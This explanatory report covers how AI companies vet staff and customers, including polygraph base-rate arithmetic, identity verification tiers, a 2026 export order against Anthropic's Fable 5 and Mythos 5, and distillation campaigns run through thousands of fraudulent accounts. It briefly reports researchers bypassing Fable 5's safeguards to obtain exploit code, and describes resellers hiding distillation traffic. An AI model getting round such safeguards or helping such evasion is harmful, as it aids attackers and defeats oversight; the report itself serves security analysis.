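If a state pressures an engineer who already works at an AI company, his identity check won't reveal it, because the check was done earlier and correctly confirmed who he was. To detect the pressure, the company would have to know about his debts, his contacts abroad or his behaviour at work. Governments have collected such information on their staff for decades, and AI companies have started to copy parts of the practice. But spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test flags many more loyal people than spies.

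### What vetting looks into

The US security clearance process is the most complete model for vetting staff. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and relatives abroad. Investigators compare the answers with records and interview people who know the applicant, and an official then decides whether to grant the clearance. Debts and foreign relatives matter because someone could use them as leverage over the applicant, but they don't automatically rule anyone out.

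A private company can ask many of the same questions, but it can't grant a clearance. A federal agency has to sponsor the applicant for classified work, and the applicant must normally be an American citizen. An AI company that required clearances for everyone near its weights would therefore lose most of the foreign staff in those jobs and depend on the government to clear the rest.

The table applies the main methods to Hallam, the hypothetical engineer whose debts a foreign officer paid off.

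| Method | What it examines | What it might reveal about Hallam |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Past conduct, according to records and people who know him | Perhaps nothing, since his history is real |
| Financial check | Debts, income and unexplained money | Large debts that vanished two years ago |
| Questions about foreign ties | Relatives, travel and contacts abroad | The officer, if Hallam admits the contact or somebody else knows of it |
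| Continuous vetting | New arrests, debts and other records after hiring | Little, unless he gets into fresh trouble |
| Monitoring at work | Logins, downloads and movements in the office | An attempt to copy the weights |
| Polygraph ("lie detector") | Pulse, breathing and sweating during questions | A reaction that a nervous but honest person might also show |

The financial check looks the most promising, but only if someone asks where the money came from. A careful officer could have disguised it as a gift from a relative.

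The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, which means automated searches of criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the government's background checks, says AI is cutting them from "months to hours". *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes software making "little tiny decisions" and passing them to a human. Faster checks would help a company that can't leave a job open for months, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

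### What AI companies do

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Ma (2026) reports these figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, and adds that most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures are good evidence that the companies are worried, but they don't show whether the new staff have caught anyone.

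Many of the recruits come from government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, Constantin reports, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. The companies have also closed off parts of their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

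Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring. That description does not show whether the company examines staff finances or foreign contacts, or repeats its checks after hiring.

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US clearance. In early 2024, the company had asked for three years' experience in a similar job. The article mentions no clearance requirement for researchers. It also relays security officers' advice to investigate employees' finances and social ties and even to use polygraphs, and notes that security teams have no veto over executives.

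OpenAI staff thought the company was slow to act on security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices, who described warnings that began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone who could open the main code store could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

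OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store doesn't contain the weights. One of the sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving security infrastructure.

Wide access makes vetting harder, because the company has to trust everyone who can see the secret. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson from the recorder in OpenAI's conference room and called for tighter controls on what employees can reach.

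### What the White House has asked for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI, and he and the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord. Neither appears to include staff vetting. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that tests the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. These controls concern what models can do, including whether they hack into systems by themselves. Companies could add staff vetting to their internal controls, but by this account they haven't promised to.

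The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect leading AI technology. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". This could be valuable, because an intelligence agency may know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, and a company has no way to look that up. But companies may decline the help, and the memorandum doesn't specify what the agencies would check.

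An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions insider risk only in a condition on the government's early access to powerful models. It doesn't require developers to vet anyone.

### Ten spies among 10,000

The best-known analysis of screening for spies is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science for the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It includes a worked example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

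An examiner has to decide how strong a reaction must be to count as failing. A lenient setting counts only strong reactions, while a sensitive one also counts weaker reactions, which catches more spies but flags more loyal people.

| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
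| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,250 |

At the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An employer who declared everyone loyal without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing at this setting lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250, yet the National Research Council found that officials in several agencies treated people who passed as "cleared" of suspicion.

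The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if you picked one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times in ten, not that the test is right 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

The published figures can be checked by assuming that the test scores of spies and loyal staff form two bell curves of equal width. An index of 0.90 puts their averages 1.81 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of spies, the cutoff must be 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average, which is 0.97 above the loyal average. About 16.6% of loyal staff, or roughly 1,660 people, score higher than that. The same calculation gives 40 for the lenient setting. Both results are close to the published ones, and rounding probably explains the small differences.

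The assumed accuracy is generous. The National Research Council found a median index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and most of those experiments asked about a specific event, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer ("Did you ever reveal classified information?"), so the index for screening is almost certainly lower. At an index of 0.86, a test that caught eight of the ten spies would also flag about 2,460 loyal people. At 0.80, it would flag about 3,630. A foreign service could also train its agents to control their reactions, which some laboratory studies suggest is possible.

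The base rate matters even more than the accuracy. If there were one spy among the 10,000 instead of ten, the sensitive setting would flag about 2,000 loyal people for each spy it caught. The real rate may well be that low. The council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. It left out at least two other agents convicted of espionage, Richard Miller and Earl Pitts, but even three in 100,000 is far below 1 in 1,000. Undetected spies would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

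The same arithmetic applies to a financial check, an interview or monitoring software that is about as accurate as a polygraph.

### Two hundred people near the weights

An AI company would probably screen far fewer people. Suppose 200 of its employees run the systems that process the weights or can request access to the weights, and the company has a test as accurate as the one in the council's example. At the sensitive setting, the test would flag about 32 loyal employees. The probability that a flagged employee is a spy depends on how many of the 200 are spies.

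| Spies among the 200 | Spies flagged, on average | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (1 in 1,000, as in the example) | 0.16 | 32 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 32 | 1 in 41 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 31 | 1 in 11 |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is only about an 18% chance that the group of 200 contains any spies. The rate at a leading AI company could be higher, because states have a strong reason to target them and no government has investigated most of them. But even with four spies in the group, 10 of every 11 people flagged would be loyal.

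The lenient setting would flag fewer than one loyal person on average, but if there were one spy, it would miss him four times out of five.

The small group does make follow-up easier, because a company can investigate 32 people, whereas a department would struggle with 1,600. But those 32 make up about a sixth of the staff who keep the models running, so suspending them during the investigation could do serious damage. The investigation would also have to be more accurate than the test that prompted it. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a better one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph.

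Repeating the test every year makes the problem worse. If the errors were independent, 41% of loyal staff would fail at least once in three years. If the same nervous people failed each time, fewer loyal staff would come under suspicion, but a spy calm enough to pass once would probably pass again.

Monitoring software raises the same difficulty more often, because it tests people every day. If it wrongly flagged 1% of staff a week, to invent a rate, the company would have about 100 false alarms a year among its 200 people. Investigators who have dismissed the last 99 may not look hard at the next one. But an alarm about a particular download gives them something definite to check, unlike a reaction on a polygraph chart.

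### What the record of clearances shows

Several of the most damaging American spies held clearances, and some passed polygraphs while they were spying. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed in 1986 and 1991. Ana Montes, Cuba's agent in the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI never took a polygraph while he was spying. The National Research Council judged that three tests in 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

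These cases prove that clearance doesn't stop every spy, but they can't show how many it does stop. A fair test would compare cleared staff with uncleared staff who have the same access, but governments don't give uncleared people secrets to run such a test.

Continuous vetting should do better against people who change after hiring, but there appears to be no public evaluation of whether it prevents espionage. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 government contractors were still pressing DCSA for basic data on its alerts, and that the agency was gathering more information on how it handles and resolves them. Those data would show how much work the system creates and how quickly officials clear it, but not whether it catches spies.

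Continuous vetting didn't stop Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, from leaking secret documents. The Defense Department had already enrolled its cleared staff in it when he began posting the documents to an online chat group in 2022. He wasn't working for a foreign state, and he had no new debts or arrests for a records search to find. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some had failed to report all they knew. Colleagues did warn their superiors, who didn't act on the warning properly.

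An employer also has to act on what vetting finds. In September, a Homeland Security inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. In July, Congress's auditors had urged the office that oversees US intelligence to act on personnel vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*). Governments find this hard even with decades of experience and legal powers that no company has.

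### Deterrence, and narrowing a list of suspects

Defenders of vetting reply that catching spies is only part of its purpose. After Hanssen's arrest, a commission led by former FBI director William Webster recommended more polygraph screening at the bureau, without taking a position on whether the test can detect lies. The recommendation still makes sense if the prospect of a test discourages people from spying, or if people confess during one.

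The National Research Council partly agreed. It thought that polygraphs probably deter some violations, put off some bad applicants and draw out admissions, but it found strikingly little scientific evidence about deterrence. It also pointed out that these benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. Employers who share that belief may relax their other precautions.

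Screening can also deter people the employer wants. The Webster commission said the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and had "a devastating effect on morale". Leading AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so an AI company that treated its staff this way could lose many to rivals.

The argument about narrowing an investigation is stronger, because the base rate is higher. Suppose the company discovers that somebody has copied part of the weights, and can tell from its logs that it must have been one of six people. Before the test, each suspect has about a 17% chance of being guilty. Failing it at the sensitive setting would raise that to 50%, compared with 0.5% for someone who fails in routine screening.

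Old vetting records can help in the same way. For years, Ames's spending did not lead the CIA to him. But in 1992, when investigators were already looking for a mole among a limited number of officers, they compared his bank records with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The records became powerful evidence because they showed that he had deposited large sums soon after those meetings.

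American law makes a similar distinction. A 1988 act bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants or staff, but lets them ask an employee to take one during an investigation into a specific loss, if the employee had access and they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. An AI company that followed the advice to polygraph its staff routinely would probably break the law, unless one of the act's narrow exceptions applied.

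Congress has had trouble deciding how much to use polygraph screening, even at nuclear laboratories. It told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph programme in light of the council's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the programme to ending screening.

### Screening by nationality

If vetting everyone is slow and inaccurate, a company might be tempted to focus on citizens of rival states, or to avoid hiring them. Two days after the Justice Department announced the arrest at OpenAI, the conservative site Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026).

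The serious case for treating nationality as a risk is that states can put pressure on their own citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told senators in 2018 that China was using professors, scientists and students to collect information, and called the threat "whole-of-society". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for extreme vetting and security clearances at AI laboratories. Clearances usually require citizenship, so this would exclude most foreign staff. He says OpenAI's personnel department had told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

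Civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Asian Americans Advancing Justice, objected to the Justice Department's China Initiative, an earlier attempt to act on such fears that began in 2018. They argued that it encouraged prosecutors to suspect scientists because of their ethnicity. The department ended the programme in February 2022, a month after it dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. It denied bias but accepted that the programme had created a perception of bias.

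The AI companies also need foreign researchers. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Where someone earned a first degree doesn't establish their nationality, and the share at any one company may differ, but a ban on foreign researchers would remove many of the people who build the models.

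Federal law limits how employers can use national origin and citizenship in vetting staff. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over their citizenship status. An employer may require citizenship where another law or a government contract does, but one that reads those exceptions too broadly risks being sued. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, accusing it of citing export rules to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

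The spy cases are weaker evidence for either side than they may seem. Herbig found that about two-thirds of American spies were native born, but the database contains only American citizens, so it can't be used to compare them with foreign staff. Linwei Ding is Chinese and the man accused at OpenAI is Saudi, but these are only two cases, and one is unproven. If 40% of a company's engineers were foreign citizens and all its engineers were equally likely to steal, two thieves would both be foreign about one time in six.

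Nationality can be treated as a screening test with an error rate. Suppose that 80 of the 200 people near the weights are foreign citizens, that each is five times as likely to be a spy as an American colleague, and that the average rate of spies across the group is 1 in 1,000. Removing all 80 would remove 77% of the expected spies but also 40% of the team, and about 519 of every 520 people removed would be loyal. The polygraph in the council's example catches slightly more spies and flags only 16% of loyal staff, and the council thought even that was too inaccurate to rely on.

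The fivefold difference is invented and probably too high for many nationalities. If a state's power over relatives is the main concern, the company can ask everyone near the weights whether they have family within reach of a hostile security service. That question would also cover an American-born engineer with parents in Shanghai, whom a nationality rule would miss.

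## Checking customers: verified accounts, nationality and distillation

An employer can interview an engineer, call her former managers and monitor her work, but an AI company may know a customer only by an email address, a payment card and the requests they send. For capabilities that could do serious harm, especially finding and exploiting software flaws, the leading companies now ask customers who they are and what they need the model for. In June 2026 the US government also expected Anthropic to block every foreign customer within about 90 minutes.

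### What customers have to show

In April 2025, OpenAI launched Verified Organization, a process for checking some of its business customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives the current rules. A business supplies its legal name and address, and may have to add a tax or registration number and official documents. The person applying may have to photograph a physical government ID and take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so somebody who wants many verified accounts needs a different person's documents for each.

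The colleagues who share the account don't have to show anything. Soon after the launch, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations and not individual users.

Both companies run separate programmes for security work, because a defender testing a network and a criminal breaking into it may ask a model for the same thing. Approved customers in OpenAI's programme, Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), get fewer refusals. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red, the tier for organisations, also reduces refusals on the company's strongest general models and some specialised ones.

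Individuals go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those that banks run, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. Unlike an identity check, the key protects against stolen logins.

Persona, an identity-checking company, first confirms an organisation's details. OpenAI then checks whether the customer is eligible and suitable, as its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes.

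Anthropic uses Persona too. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. The further evidence applicants must provide depends on how dangerous the work is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Extra evidence | What approval allows | Approved users |
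|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | A description of the work; organisations also attest to basic account security | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of expertise, such as an industry accreditation; a promise that staff have had background checks | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Up to 75 |
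| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test systems such as power grids; a list of work that the tier below blocks | The highest-risk tests of critical systems | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. All three tiers now include Mythos models.

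The public criteria for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave out Mythos, are much vaguer. In August Anthropic wrote that it was expanding the project with the government's help and focusing on protectors of critical infrastructure who meet "strict security control requirements".

### How customers lose access

An individual who switches off the required account security can lose Daybreak approval, even though OpenAI still regards her as correctly identified. Organisations face stricter terms, which appear in English on the Albanian version of OpenAI's application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. They must report any change to the information they gave OpenAI, may not share or sell their access without written consent, and must cover certain costs if someone misuses their credentials. OpenAI can suspend an organisation whenever it thinks this necessary.

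Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Customers may not use the programme to serve their own clients without separate approval. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform adds more people than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

These programmes collect good evidence of who is applying, such as an ID and a selfie, and reasonable evidence that the applicant qualifies for access, such as a business registration or an accreditation that helps show they do security work. They collect much less evidence about whether the applicant can be trusted. For Red Team Access, the customer's organisation has to attest that it runs background checks, so up to 75 people may use the model without Anthropic examining any of them. Professional certificates show skill, which a team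 working for a foreign intelligence service could also have.

Vetted security companies have abused special access before. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firm whose identity and line of business were never in doubt, from a programme that gives security companies early details of software flaws. The firm had broken its confidentiality agreement.

The AI companies therefore keep monitoring customers after approving them. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards.

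### The order of 12 June

None of these programmes was designed to sort customers by nationality. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21pm that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order in the letter as covering any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

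Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available.

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

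On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence and asked whether the department had warned Anthropic or given it a chance to fix the problem first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order in advance and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

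The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power to test them.

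The remedy did not depend on nationality, which suggests that nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, it would have cut off a hospital's security team in Canada but not the American criminal. The case for the order is that foreign intelligence services were the greater danger and the government had to act before it fully understood the problem. But an intelligence service can borrow an American's account, as North Korean workers have borrowed American identities, so even a perfect nationality check might have kept out more defenders than spies.

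### Identity, residence and citizenship

Anthropic could not have carried out the order by checking either where requests came from or which country had issued each customer's ID, as the four hypothetical users in the table show. The last column follows the export rules, which don't count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign.

| User | Connects from | Document shown | Foreign under the order? |
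|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa | Seattle | Washington driving licence | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with permanent US residence | Boston | Chinese passport | No |
| Citizen of both the US and Britain | New York | British passport | No |
| American working abroad | Berlin | US passport | No, though the letter also covered sending the models abroad |

A rule based on location would wrongly admit the engineer in Seattle and treat the American in Berlin as foreign. A rule based on the issuing country would get the other three users wrong. Anthropic could be certain of all four people's real names and still not know whom to cut off. To find out, it would have to ask about second passports and immigration status, then check the answers against records it may not be able to search.

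Anthropic's ID check accepts driving licences, and most of its customers had not been through the check anyway. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their business customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

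Similar confusion can arise in ordinary verification. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries on its list. In a post on the company's forum titled *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport would rule somebody out wherever they lived. The answer matters to a Russian who left years ago and now works for a German company, because her passport records her citizenship but not her residence or employer.

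Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve businesses that are more than half owned from China or another country where it doesn't offer its models, even if they are based in Singapore or London. To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to know who owns the customer, which an applicant's passport and office address don't show.

### Whether using a model exports it

Commerce based the order on its power over exports. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The article calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered all foreigners everywhere.

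Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out two main weaknesses in the legal case. The rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to citizens of every country. The letter also didn't identify any military intelligence use.

The other weakness is that customers may not receive any controlled technology. Under American rules, showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But this requires a "release" of the technology, and Fable 5 users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so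 badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

The government's best reply is that, because of distillation, selling a model's answers may give away part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The comparison is good for a customer who asks a few hundred questions, but less convincing for a rival that collects millions of answers to build a competing model.

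A company filed a lawsuit against the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later, leaving the question open.

The argument that a release has occurred is much stronger for employees who work directly with the weights, because they handle the technology itself. Weights once had their own export control, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download and closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

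In May 2025, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The rule was still legally in effect, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against it. Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the Commerce Department formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Hamamoto (2026), the repeal removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

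Under the same November rule, data centres may now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export law now has a detailed rule on renting out the chips that run a model, but no entry for the model's weights. General export law still applies, and Commerce could send another letter like the one in June.

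### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese AI companies have good reason to get round its restrictions on customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
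|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and using software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

Much of the access came through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell their use to customers Anthropic would turn away. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from its other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

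The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, about what a keen programmer might send in a few weeks, so an investigator looking at one account might have seen nothing odd. Anthropic says it found the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and matching timing, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

Anthropic competes with all three companies and has lobbied for tighter export controls, and outsiders can't examine the logs behind its accusations. None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions. The DeepSeek figure is also small enough that it might reflect testing and comparison as much as training. But OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from.

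On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about distillation that named six Chinese firms. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The warning strengthens the accusations because intelligence agencies can collect evidence that an AI company can't. But it isn't fully independent if the agencies relied partly on what the companies told them.

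An ID check would make bulk accounts more expensive. If each account required a different person, a network of 24,000 accounts would need the documents and faces of 24,000 people. At an invented price of $50 each, renting those identities would cost $1.2 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding that many willing people and keeping them all quiet would probably be harder than paying them.

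The network could respond by sending more requests through fewer accounts. An individual's account would stand out at that volume, but a business's might not. Thirteen million exchanges over a hundred days is 130,000 a day, and a popular app built on Claude might send that many. A distiller might therefore do better by posing as one company than by inventing thousands of individual customers.

### How easily a company can hide its owner

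The best evidence on how businesses check such customers comes from outside AI. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to establish their clients' real identities, because criminals hide money through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper.

Posing as consultants, the three researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Some emails seemed to come from harmless customers, while others hinted at corruption or terrorism. The researchers published the results in 2012 as *Global Shell Games*.

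Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standards more often than firms in the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the email offered extra money to avoid the rules, firms asked for certified documents much less often.

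The researchers randomly assigned the emails, so differences in the replies reflect what the customer wrote and not which firms received which message. The experiment also measured what firms did when they thought a real customer was asking. Its main limit is that it tested only whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would have detected a forgery.

A customer can also shop around. If 22% of replies come from firms that skip the check, and firms behave independently, a customer who gets ten replies has about a 92% chance of finding at least one such firm. Average compliance is therefore a poor measure of protection when an attacker needs only one lax firm.

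A registration number shows an AI company that a customer's business exists, but often not who controls it. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a law that would have made them report their real owners to the government. A distiller who owned an American shell company could truthfully supply a legal name, an address and a registration number, then pay a real employee to show her passport. An AI company could still notice that the business had no products or history. Anthropic asks more of small security firms, including that they be at least a year old and have two testers with recognised certificates. A state could meet those requirements by buying an existing firm.

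The experiment also suggests that leaving checks to the seller is risky. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly avoided this problem in their security programmes, because customers who come through a cloud company still need the developer's approval. Ordinary accounts are easier to resell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that sell access to leading models, found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and that in about 46% of tests the model behind the service didn't match the one advertised. Many people who buy resold access are evidently researchers who face high prices or regional restrictions, and their requests help hide a distiller's traffic.

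### Whether stricter checks reduced misuse

Neither company appears to have published figures on misuse before and after it tightened its checks, although they have had several chances to collect them. OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for student accounts, start-ups and security researchers, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most, and in April it began asking some users for a passport or other ID. The agencies' September warning suggests that distillation was still a serious problem after these changes, but it might have been worse without them.

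Counts of closed accounts, like counts of blocked impostors, wouldn't be enough to show whether a new check reduces misuse. Suppose a company closes 1,000 abusive accounts a month before the check and 600 a month afterwards. If it catches half of all abusive accounts in both periods, the total has fallen from 2,000 to 1,200. But if the remaining attackers are harder to spot and it now catches only 30%, there are still 2,000. New models complicate the comparison further because they attract new attackers and come with new filters.

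Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable and Mythos up to August, but that isn't good evidence that the ID checks work either. Mythos had few users then, and Fable's classifiers blocked much of what an attacker would want, so Anthropic might have found none even without ID checks.

Better tests are possible. A company could introduce a check in some countries a few months before others and compare how much fraud it later finds in each group. It could track the price of resold accounts, which should rise if the checks make accounts harder to get. Or it could copy the shell-company experiment and pay testers to apply with forged IDs and invented businesses. That would show how many fake customers get approved, though not how many approved customers go on to misuse the model.

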